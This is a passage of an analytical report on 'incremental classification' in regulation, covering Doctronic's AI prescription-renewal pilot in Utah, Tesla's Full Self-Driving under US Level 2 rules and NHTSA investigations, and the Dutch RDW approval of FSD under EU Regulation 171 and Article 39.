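This is incremental classification with human services as the predicates, and the office acknowledged the comparison's limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's patients have chronic diseases, for which a long medical history matters most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason whenever a patient declined to share them.

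It also proposed tighter limits on particular drugs. Clinical experts had removed several risky drugs before the launch but left flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, on the list. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to drugs of this kind, the office proposed removing it. For certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the office wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before each refill and a physician to see the patient after about 90 days. A fixed list of drugs works well against creep, because Doctronic cannot widen the AI's role by making it more capable. But the list itself can be wrong, as it was when the experts left a dangerous drug on it.

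If the office's account of refill queues is right, a human signature is weak evidence that anyone checked, which also matters for the Cures Act exclusion. The office admits that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Better evidence would come from watching clinicians use the software. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a study of a four-week pilot in an emergency department, found that the system was safe to introduce but that clinicians used it less and less. That mildly eases the fear that doctors will quickly come to depend on such tools. The study doesn't show whether the clinicians who kept using the system examined the reasons for its advice.

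### The argument over a light rule

The best reason for a light rule is access to care. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to one estimate in the Utah office's memorandum, and the wait for a first appointment can be weeks or months. Researchers have linked failure to take prescribed drugs to some 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. An AI that renews prescriptions within minutes could prevent some of these deaths, though many patients stop taking their drugs for reasons that faster renewal would not fix.

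Doctronic's own figures are less persuasive. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that in a company study of urgent-care telehealth cases, the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases, and its treatment plans were consistent with theirs in 99%. But urgent care is a different task from managing a chronic disease, and the AI and the clinician could agree and both be wrong.

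Light regulation of software that only advises doctors can spare developers months of review, and the doctor remains responsible for the patient. The possibility of a malpractice claim gives the doctor a reason to check the advice. But a doctor can check only what the software shows, and no regulator will have tested whether a risk score is accurate. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has been too strict with low-risk software, worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

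The argument from liability weakens as the doctor's role shrinks, unless the company takes on the responsibility. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims over renewals in the pilot, because the AI was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

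## Driver assistance that stays at Level 2 in the United States

Much like the Cures Act exclusion for clinical software, US road rules are based on the assumption that a person checks what the machine does. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) now turns and crosses junctions in city traffic, but it still counts as driver assistance, the category Tesla claimed for it in 2019, because the driver has to supervise it.

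### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels in a standard called J3016. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters* summarises them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
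| 3 | Does most of the driving, but may ask the driver to take over | The car, until it asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within certain areas or conditions | The car |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | The car |

The line between Levels 2 and 3 depends mainly on who is responsible for watching the road rather than on what the system can do. A Level 2 system that can drive across a city still needs its driver to supervise, while a driver using a Level 3 system that works only in slow motorway traffic may look away. However much a manufacturer improves its software, the system stays at Level 2 until the manufacturer takes over responsibility for watching the road.

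### California's permits

California has regulated autonomous vehicles under a law of 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a new set of rules in April 2026. They apply to Levels 3 to 5. A company goes through three stages, each with its own permit:

1. It tests its cars with a test driver, who must watch the road and the system and be able to take over at once.
2. It tests them with nobody in the driver's seat.
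3. It deploys them to the public.

A company must cover 50,000 miles with ordinary cars in each testing phase, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. It must also describe its safety case, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company may carry members of the public during tests but may not charge them.

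The California DMV announced that permit holders have to report system failures, hard braking, stranded cars and miles travelled. It dropped an older requirement to report every time a test driver switched the system off because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, those reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and offered little insight into safety. The only takeovers companies now have to report are those that follow a malfunction. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond (Covington, 2026).

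Makers of Level 2 systems have faced none of these requirements. California's previous definition of an autonomous vehicle, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, expressly excluded driver assistance that cannot operate the car without human control or monitoring.

### Full Self-Driving from 2019 to 2026

Tesla told the DMV in 2019 and 2020 that FSD belonged at Level 2. In an email of 28 December 2020, its lawyer Eric Williams wrote that FSD "builds from Autopilot and is also representative of SAE Level 2", as Autoblog reported. Autopilot was Tesla's earlier, more basic system, which combined cruise control with steering. Williams's statement is an example of incremental classification because it describes FSD as an extension of Autopilot at the same level.

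The comparison was reasonable at the time. FSD could summon a parked car, respond to stop signs and change lanes, but it could not yet steer on city streets. By 2025 federal investigators were studying how it behaved at traffic lights, in turning lanes and beside oncoming traffic. Tesla also began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it sent existing cars a software update that was supposed to detect when camera visibility was poor.

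FSD fits the definition of creep because its range of use grew through many updates without reaching a review threshold in California. The threshold depended on whether a human had to supervise, and Tesla never removed the supervision requirement from customers' cars. FSD was still legally a Level 2 system in October 2026, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

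### The argument from design intent

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, argued in 2021 that Tesla had classified FSD at the wrong level. Under section 8.2 of J3016, he wrote, a feature's level depends on what its maker ultimately intends it to do. Companies often test Level 4 cars with a human in the driver's seat, and this does not make the cars Level 2. Tesla's name for the feature, its promotional videos and its talk of robotaxis suggested that it meant FSD to work without a driver eventually. If so, FSD was a Level 4 feature that customers were testing. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen then examined Tesla's correspondence with the DMV and concluded that the beta version of FSD was Level 4.

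The distinction matters for safety because the human has a different job in each case. Koopman points out that a company testing a Level 4 car should use skilled safety drivers, for whom SAE has a separate standard. A company selling a Level 2 car has to make it acceptably safe with ordinary drivers, who grow complacent.

Tesla's position is that FSD is Level 2, whatever the company hopes to build later, because it needs a fully attentive driver at all times. In Tesla's favour, customers still have to supervise FSD five years after 2021, so it looks less like a brief test on the way to Level 4 than it did then. Intent is also hard for a regulator to prove, and a company could avoid the stricter category by talking less about its plans.

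But the public evidence of Tesla's intent is unusually good. From May 2021 its website described the system as designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV calls this line false advertising because the cars could not drive themselves then and still cannot. Koopman's argument depends only on what the system is designed to do, and the line can be accurate about that even if it is wrong about what the cars do today.

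The 2026 rules move partway towards Koopman's position. They define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Levels 3 to 5, and no longer exclude driver assistance from the definition. The presence of a human monitor no longer affects whether a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle. To decide whether a car is autonomous, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and news coverage.

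Tesla could still contest such a decision. The definition also describes an autonomous vehicle as one that "is capable of operating" without a human monitor, and the DMV has found that Tesla's cars are not capable of this. The new wording gives the DMV a way to move FSD into the stricter category, but the move isn't automatic.

### The ruling on "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The DMV has so far acted against the names Tesla gives its driver assistance features. It filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge found "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California.

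On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla avoided the sales suspension, according to a headline carried by Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that by July 2026 Tesla had stopped putting Autopilot on new cars.

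The new name makes it clearer to buyers that they must supervise the system, which may lead some of them to be more careful. The name also supports Tesla's claim that the system is Level 2. The ruling did not require Tesla to change or test the software.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla added a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not supervise one as Level 2 requires.

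The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, treats Tesla's robotaxis as a different kind of product from its customers' cars. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) refers to an "Automated Driving System" in the robotaxis. NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 robotaxis, including both Model Ys and Cybercabs. It describes FSD in customers' Model Ys as driver assistance.

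The public doesn't know how much software Tesla's robotaxis share with its customers' cars. NHTSA's filings on the robotaxis don't include this information, and Tesla redacts the software version in its crash reports for customers' cars. Knowing it would help to settle the dispute over design intent. If a customer's car runs nearly the same software as a robotaxi, they are in different categories only because of where they drive and who is watching them. If Tesla has built a substantially different system for the robotaxis, it has a much stronger case for keeping FSD at Level 2.

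The two kinds of crash report also differ in how much the public can read. In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported, but it has not done the same for crashes involving customers' cars. According to Electrek, most of the robotaxi crashes were not the system's fault, though a few were worrying.

### Do drivers keep watching?

The safety of a Level 2 system depends on the driver's supervision. After a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA spent nearly two years examining driver supervision of Autopilot. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers about two million cars, states that the system's controls may be insufficient to prevent crashes "due to lack of driver engagement".

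The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In March 2026, it blamed two fatal crashes in cars with Level 2 systems on drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, according to Covington's (2026) review of federal vehicle policy. It also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) write safety regulations for Level 2. Although the board faulted the drivers, its recommendation implies that manufacturers can do something about overreliance.

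NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers sleeping or not paying attention, 17 of them from 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The cars track the driver's eyes, head and steering, but some owners defeat the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the car drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

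Videos can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many attentive drivers went unfilmed. But the owner's remark suggests why creep would be dangerous. Drivers stay alert when the system makes a mistake every few miles, but have little reason to watch once it goes months without one. Each improvement makes the car safer without the driver's help but may also weaken the supervision that justifies classifying it as Level 2. Total risk rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

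Tesla could probably measure this, since its cars monitor their drivers. As part of an investigation of traffic violations by FSD, NHTSA has asked how the car classified the driver's attention in the seconds before each crash.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and poor visibility

NHTSA opened that investigation in October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, sometimes after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Other Teslas moved into oncoming lanes.

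The investigators want to know whether sudden moves of this kind "forestall the driver's supervision". In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. If so, the drivers were not paying attention, and Tesla's monitoring failed to make them. If not, Level 2's assumption that a driver can supervise the system was wrong for those manoeuvres.

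The investigation still appears to be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. Tesla asked for more time in January 2026 because it had 8,313 records left to check by hand for possible traffic violations, according to NHTSA (2026). A later NHTSA filing shows that in March Tesla received an extension to 13 April to answer a question about every relevant change it had made to the system. A complete answer would provide a history of how FSD developed between updates, which outsiders lack.

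A separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility has gone further. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that glare or something in the air was blinding its cameras or did not warn the driver until just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla later updated the detection system and estimated that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks limitations in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to under-report such crashes for part of the period.

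### What the crash reports leave out

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. A revised order took effect in June 2025. It treats Level 2 more leniently than the higher levels, as Scientific American and ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) explain:

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
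|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, injured or struck pedestrian or cyclist, or inflated airbag | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Towed car, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Other damage of more than $1,000 | Generally no report | Report within a month |

The deadline for reporting serious crashes had been 24 hours. NHTSA said the change would remove unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. For Level 2, though, minor crashes may be the first sign that an update has made something worse. If a car gently hits a guardrail after an update and is towed away, its manufacturer does not have to report the crash.

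The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: a description of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for. Electrek found that Tesla had been hiding the description in 99.9% of its reports since long before the 2025 change. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of theirs. Tesla's redactions matter more than other companies' would because Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 in total. Its share may be high simply because its customers drive more miles with the system on.

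By October 2026, Electrek had matched nine of the redacted reports to fatal crashes that newspapers had covered as ordinary accidents. In one of these crashes, on 22 August 2026, a Model Y crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's federal report lists the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added further cases in November.

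These matches show that public accounts of a crash often omit the automation, but they don't show that the automation caused the crash. A system can be on while the driver presses a pedal, and the 30-second window also includes crashes that happened after the driver had switched it off. The public can't tell Autopilot from FSD because the software version is hidden. NHTSA can see the full reports, but it sometimes receives them late. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla's late filings, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

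### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla's best answer to these concerns would be proof that supervised FSD is safer than ordinary driving. Its chief financial officer has reportedly said that a car using FSD is "10x safer", and Elon Musk has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise the comparison. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), raises four main objections:

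- Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' airbags inflated and compared them with national figures for crashes after which a car was towed, a much broader group.
- It compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- Its cars report crashes automatically over a data connection, which a severe crash can destroy.

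The first objection is the most damaging because the problem it identifies can make Teslas look safer than other cars when they aren't. If three crashes end with a towed car for every one that inflates an airbag, a Tesla exactly as safe as the average car would look three times as safe. The five-second rule could have a similar effect if drivers tend to switch FSD off when it does something alarming.

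*Article 39*, which Tesla prepared for European regulators, provides better evidence than the slogan. It compares FSD with manual driving in Tesla's own cars, by type of road and with and without other active safety features. This accounts for the difference in the age of the cars and much of the difference in roads. Tesla concedes that these studies do not control for traffic density. People may also switch FSD off when driving gets difficult, so the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving.

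Independent researchers can't calculate a crash rate from the public reports because NHTSA's crash order does not collect miles driven. The agency asked Tesla for monthly miles driven with FSD on as part of the investigation it opened in October 2025. It may already have the figures for a proper comparison, but it has not published one.

### Federal bills

The main federal bill on self-driving cars would leave the regulation of Level 2 unchanged. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving systems and allow companies to remove manual controls. Cannon reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that the bill went to a House subcommittee in February. Covington describes it as a framework for automated driving systems and vehicles equipped with them, which means Level 3 and above.

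Two other bills hardly change this. The BUILD America 250 Act focuses on commercial vehicles such as driverless trucks. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would have NHTSA help educate consumers about automation. That education could reach drivers who use Level 2 systems, but it would not set standards for the systems. When Covington wrote in mid-2026, NHTSA had not responded to the NTSB's call for Level 2 safety rules.

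If Congress passed strict rules only for automated driving systems, the regulatory gap between those systems and Level 2 driver assistance would widen, and manufacturers would have more reason to keep a human formally in charge.

### Which harms a stricter category might have prevented

Some crashes would have happened in any category. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the software was not to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). The other cases are harder to judge:

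| Problem | Could a stricter category have helped? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pressed the accelerator | Probably not | The finding is preliminary |
| Driver asleep or distracted | Probably, if only professional test drivers could use the system | Nobody knows how often this causes crashes |
| FSD ran a red light or entered the wrong lane | Possibly | Even a professional may have too little time |
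| FSD missed glare or other poor visibility | Possibly | The review might not have tested for it |
| Fatal crash with a redacted report | Unknown | The public can't see what the system did |

The argument that the Level 2 classification caused harm is strongest where a customer missed a mistake that a trained driver would have corrected. If regulators had accepted Koopman's argument in 2021, Tesla would have needed test permits in California, and ordinary customers there could not have used FSD in its form at the time until Tesla had permission to deploy it. That would have protected customers and the people around them from an unfinished system's errors.

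Moving FSD to Level 4 would have done much less outside California. The state's permits do not apply in Maryland, where several of the red-light incidents happened. At the federal level, manufacturers certify their own cars, even the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification on the day the taxis entered commercial service (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). For most of the country, then, the change would mainly have brought fuller crash reports, which might have exposed the visibility problem sooner but would not have kept the cars off the road.

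California's review might also miss such a fault. The 2026 rules require a company to describe how it tested for known and unknown dangers, and glare is an obvious one. But the DMV reads the company's description of its evidence and does not require all of the evidence itself. The fatal visibility crash happened in November 2023, before these rules existed. Systems in the higher category also crash. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, whose automated cars in Texas had trouble changing lanes and responding to other vehicles.

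If supervised FSD does prevent crashes, a stricter category would also have done harm by making customers wait for it. Tesla's evidence makes some benefit plausible but comes nowhere near proving that the cars are ten times safer. Rules within Level 2 could avoid much of this harm. NHTSA could require driver monitoring that a photograph cannot fool, or bring back reports of minor crashes after updates, without taking the system away from drivers who use it carefully. Courts already apply some pressure of this kind. In 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a crash involving Autopilot, even though the driver was supposed to be supervising, and ordered it to pay more than $240 million (Fortune, 2026).

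## Europe's approval of driver assistance that starts its own manoeuvres

European regulators have now examined cars that start overtaking or changing lanes on their own, and have kept them in the assistance category, partly by widening that category. They did this under a system of prior approval, which ought to make creep difficult because a regulator sees a more capable system before customers do. In the European Union, a national vehicle authority has to approve each type of vehicle or component before it is sold, whereas carmakers in the United States certify their own cars.

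### How Regulation 171 expanded

Most of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body. Its Regulation 171, which entered into force in 2024 (United Nations, 2024), covers driver control assistance systems. These systems steer and control speed together, while the driver remains responsible for everything the car does.

WP.29 has expanded the regulation in phases. At first the driver had to start or confirm each manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Under the newest version, the 02 series of amendments, the car can start a manoeuvre without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), drivers may take their hands off the wheel during such manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep them on it on all other roads, including city streets. In both cases the car checks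 that the driver is looking ahead.

A working party of WP.29 endorsed the 02 series in January 2026. Extracts from its minutes appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's delegate asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before amending the regulation again. Norway's delegate asked much the same. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. Norway's delegate also warned that the extra freedom might bring driver assistance "too close to ADS" (automated driving systems).

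The chair's reply did not answer the question. If each phase only adds uses, nobody has to show how drivers coped with the last phase before starting the next. This resembles the chain of comparisons behind a 510(k), except that the rule expands as well as the product. In the process's favour, governments took each step openly and by vote, so anyone can see when the category widened and who objected.

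WP.29's administrative committee adopted the 02 series at its session of 22–26 June 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) gives no date of effect. The UN notifies the countries that apply the regulation, and an amendment enters into force unless a blocking minority of them objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). The 02 series therefore cannot take effect before late December 2026.

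### Where responsibility passes to the car

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems, which keep the car in its lane on motorways and similar roads and let the driver look away. WP.29 originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Manufacturers have to show that the systems are safe with nobody watching, which is much harder than showing this with an attentive driver.

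Two cars might therefore overtake a lorry in the same way but fall under different regulations. If the system fails, the driver is responsible in one car, while in the other the system was supposed to be in control.

Tesla's figures suggest why a manufacturer would choose the assistance category. Its customers in North America drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in 2025 on the hardware it wants to use in Europe, some 4.5 times as many as in 2024. Over 700 million of those miles were on roads other than highways, according to Tesla, and Regulation 157 does not cover such roads. In the Netherlands, nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres within ten weeks or so of its approval. An assistance system can reach ordinary customers on almost any road while they stay responsible for its mistakes. (The figures can't reveal Tesla's motives. It may simply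 not have a system for customers' cars that is safe unsupervised.)

In June 2026, WP.29 also adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, covering cars, buses and lorries. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, had asked beforehand in its *Briefing* (2026) why regulators would expand assistance just as they were creating a proper route for automation. A defender of the expansion could reply that few systems can yet meet the standard for automation, and that drivers may benefit from less capable ones in the meantime. That reply depends on evidence that supervised systems make driving safer, and China and Norway had asked for such evidence.

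### The legal basis of the Dutch approval

FSD did not comply with Regulation 171, so the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 by combining that regulation with exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law (Electrek, 2026). Article 39 allows a national authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it. Other member states may recognise it for their own roads while the EU decides whether to extend it to all of them.

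Tesla asked for five exemptions from the 01 series, the previous version of Regulation 171. They would allow the system to:

1. start manoeuvres on motorways without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor them;
2. do the same on all other roads;
3. start a manoeuvre even if the car has detected an inattentive driver or is already warning one;
4. corner harder than the regulation permits;
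5. exceed the speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

The first request roughly matches what the 02 series allows on motorways. The second goes further, since the 02 series still requires hands on the wheel in towns and on country roads. Six days after the approval, ETSC wrote to RDW that the system appeared to exceed even the forthcoming rules (ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026)). In its public explanations, RDW confirms that drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but does not discuss the five requests one by one.

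If the Commission authorises the Dutch approval for the whole EU, Article 40 of the same law requires it to seek a matching amendment to Regulation 171, a step ETSC discusses in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. One company's exemption could then become part of the ordinary rules for every manufacturer, much as a device authorised through De Novo can become the predicate for competitors' devices.

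### Tesla's and RDW's case

Tesla defends classifying FSD as Level 2 by citing the same section of the SAE standard that Koopman used to argue for Level 4. Koopman based his argument on what Tesla ultimately meant to build, while Tesla bases its argument on how the present product divides responsibility between car and driver. Tesla adds that FSD's ability to handle a wide range of driving situations does not change its classification.

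RDW also stresses that the driver remains responsible, and presents the approval as one of a series. BMW already has approval for driving on motorways with hands off the wheel and automated lane changes, and Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-off motorway driving. "And now Tesla has an approval", RDW writes. This is incremental classification, and it works better for some roads than for others, because the BMW and Ford approvals are reasonable precedents for motorways but weak ones for a city junction with cyclists.

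Besides relying on precedent, RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. No regulator examined FSD in this way before American customers used it.

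It is harder to say how much the tests prove. Tesla's largest studies are American. On roads other than highways, Tesla found 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD on than when people themselves drove Teslas with modern safety features. But RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. That could be a reason to discount the American investigations of red-light running and poor visibility when judging the European version, but it would also be a reason to discount Tesla's American results.

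RDW avoids this inconsistency by using European data to compare test cars running FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. The European evidence on crashes is limited, though. Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove about 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collision caused by FSD. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles (793,000 ÷ 3).

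Automatic emergency braking happens more often than crashes, so its rate is more informative. Tesla found that it was 77–97% rarer in Europe with FSD on. But engineers were supervising FSD, while ordinary customers drove the comparison cars. A professional who expects the system to fail may be more likely to step in before the emergency brakes do than a customer who has trusted it for months.

RDW became more cautious in describing FSD's safety. In April it wrote that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was calling FSD "at least as safe" as those systems. Article 39 may require only the weaker claim, but RDW has not explained the change.

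### What the public can see of the review

The safety case is partly public, because Tesla has published a long dashboard of its evidence. RDW has not released the full file, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. ETSC asked RDW to publish the evidence that FSD improves safety, a description of the driver monitoring system, and data on how quickly people react with their hands off the wheel. These requests concern the main doubt about the approval, and RDW could probably answer some of them without revealing how the software works.

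In June, Reuters reported that independent researchers regarded the safety statistics Tesla had given RDW as misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). RDW replied that Tesla had not misled it. In October, Reuters obtained emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000 (Lambert, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, 2026). The emails do not establish that RDW dropped a test it would otherwise have done.

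### The driver stays liable

ETSC mainly objects that the car may do more and more while the driver stays fully liable. It expects drivers to grow less attentive as systems improve. The camera can detect whether a driver is facing the road, but not whether they are thinking about it. ETSC is especially worried about roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, where a driver may have no time to override a manoeuvre the car has started.

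The assistance category does have its own safeguards. Sensors in a Tesla check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives escalating warnings. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. Repeated inattention locks the driver out of the system for a time.

Tesla's third exemption would weaken the link between this monitoring and what the car does. Tesla defends it with data on 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had warned the driver in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5% of cases, but that is nearly 13 million lane changes made just after the system had classed the driver as inattentive. Tesla can fairly answer that collisions during lane changes were much rarer with FSD than with manual driving. But Tesla's figures come from the North American monitoring system, and Europe's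 version may differ.

Manufacturers must also report to the approval authority on how a system performs in use. For FSD, RDW has changed these reports from yearly to monthly. National authorities can exchange information on incidents through a shared database. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes the guidance WP.29 adopted for this database.

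These reports go to regulators, and the EU has no agency that collects them centrally, investigates crashes independently and publishes what it finds. ETSC says this leaves Europe "driving blind" compared with the United States. The comparison slightly overstates how much the American system discloses, because Tesla redacts so much, but outsiders there can at least count the reports and match some of them to known crashes.

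So far RDW has reported no serious problem. In June it said that the 24 million kilometres had passed "without any relevant incidents", though it did not define "relevant". In late November it said that no relevant incident since April had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is mildly reassuring about common failures but is almost no evidence about deaths. In ordinary Dutch traffic, roughly one person is killed per 200 million kilometres, so a system as dangerous as the average driver would probably have covered 24 million kilometres without a death.

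The system showed less serious faults in a Belgian test, where it sped and tried to pass cyclists illegally, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026).

### A new name and a lower speed margin

By 12 June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval. Other governments were more sceptical. Nordic officials raised concerns about speeding, winter driving and the name "Full Self-Driving" when the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles first discussed the system on 5 May (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*, 2026). The committee did not vote at that meeting or after a second discussion.

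The dispute over speed concerned a function that let drivers set the car to exceed the limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on member states to reject this and another speed function. In 98% of the high-speed cases in Tesla's European sample, FSD drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. That may make speeding less dangerous, but it doesn't answer the legal objection, because the car is still exceeding the limit.

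Germany said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the system's name and cut the speed margin to 10%. In October Tesla renamed the system in Europe to Tesla Assisted Driving. On 3 November RDW approved the lower margin at Tesla's request (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system can now drive at most 55 km/h on a 50 km/h street, and the margin returns to zero each time the car starts. Later that month RDW also approved a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026).

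The Dutch approval, the first stage of review under Article 39, had allowed the 50% margin. Tesla cut it during the second stage, after governments whose votes it needed objected. Regulators secured these changes without moving the system to a stricter category.

RDW found that the November update would not harm the way the system drives and that the original approval document needed no amendment, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). A lower speed margin is an easy case. An update that added capability would better test whether prior approval prevents creep, because RDW would have to decide whether to compare the new version with the last one or with the system it examined for 18 months.

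### The vote that may take place on 15 December

Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November. Italy endorsed it later that month, bringing the number of supporting member states to 12 out of 27, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 member states that together hold 65% of the EU's population. A government's decision to allow the system on its own roads is separate from its vote in the committee, so the count of 12 is only a rough guide to the committee vote.

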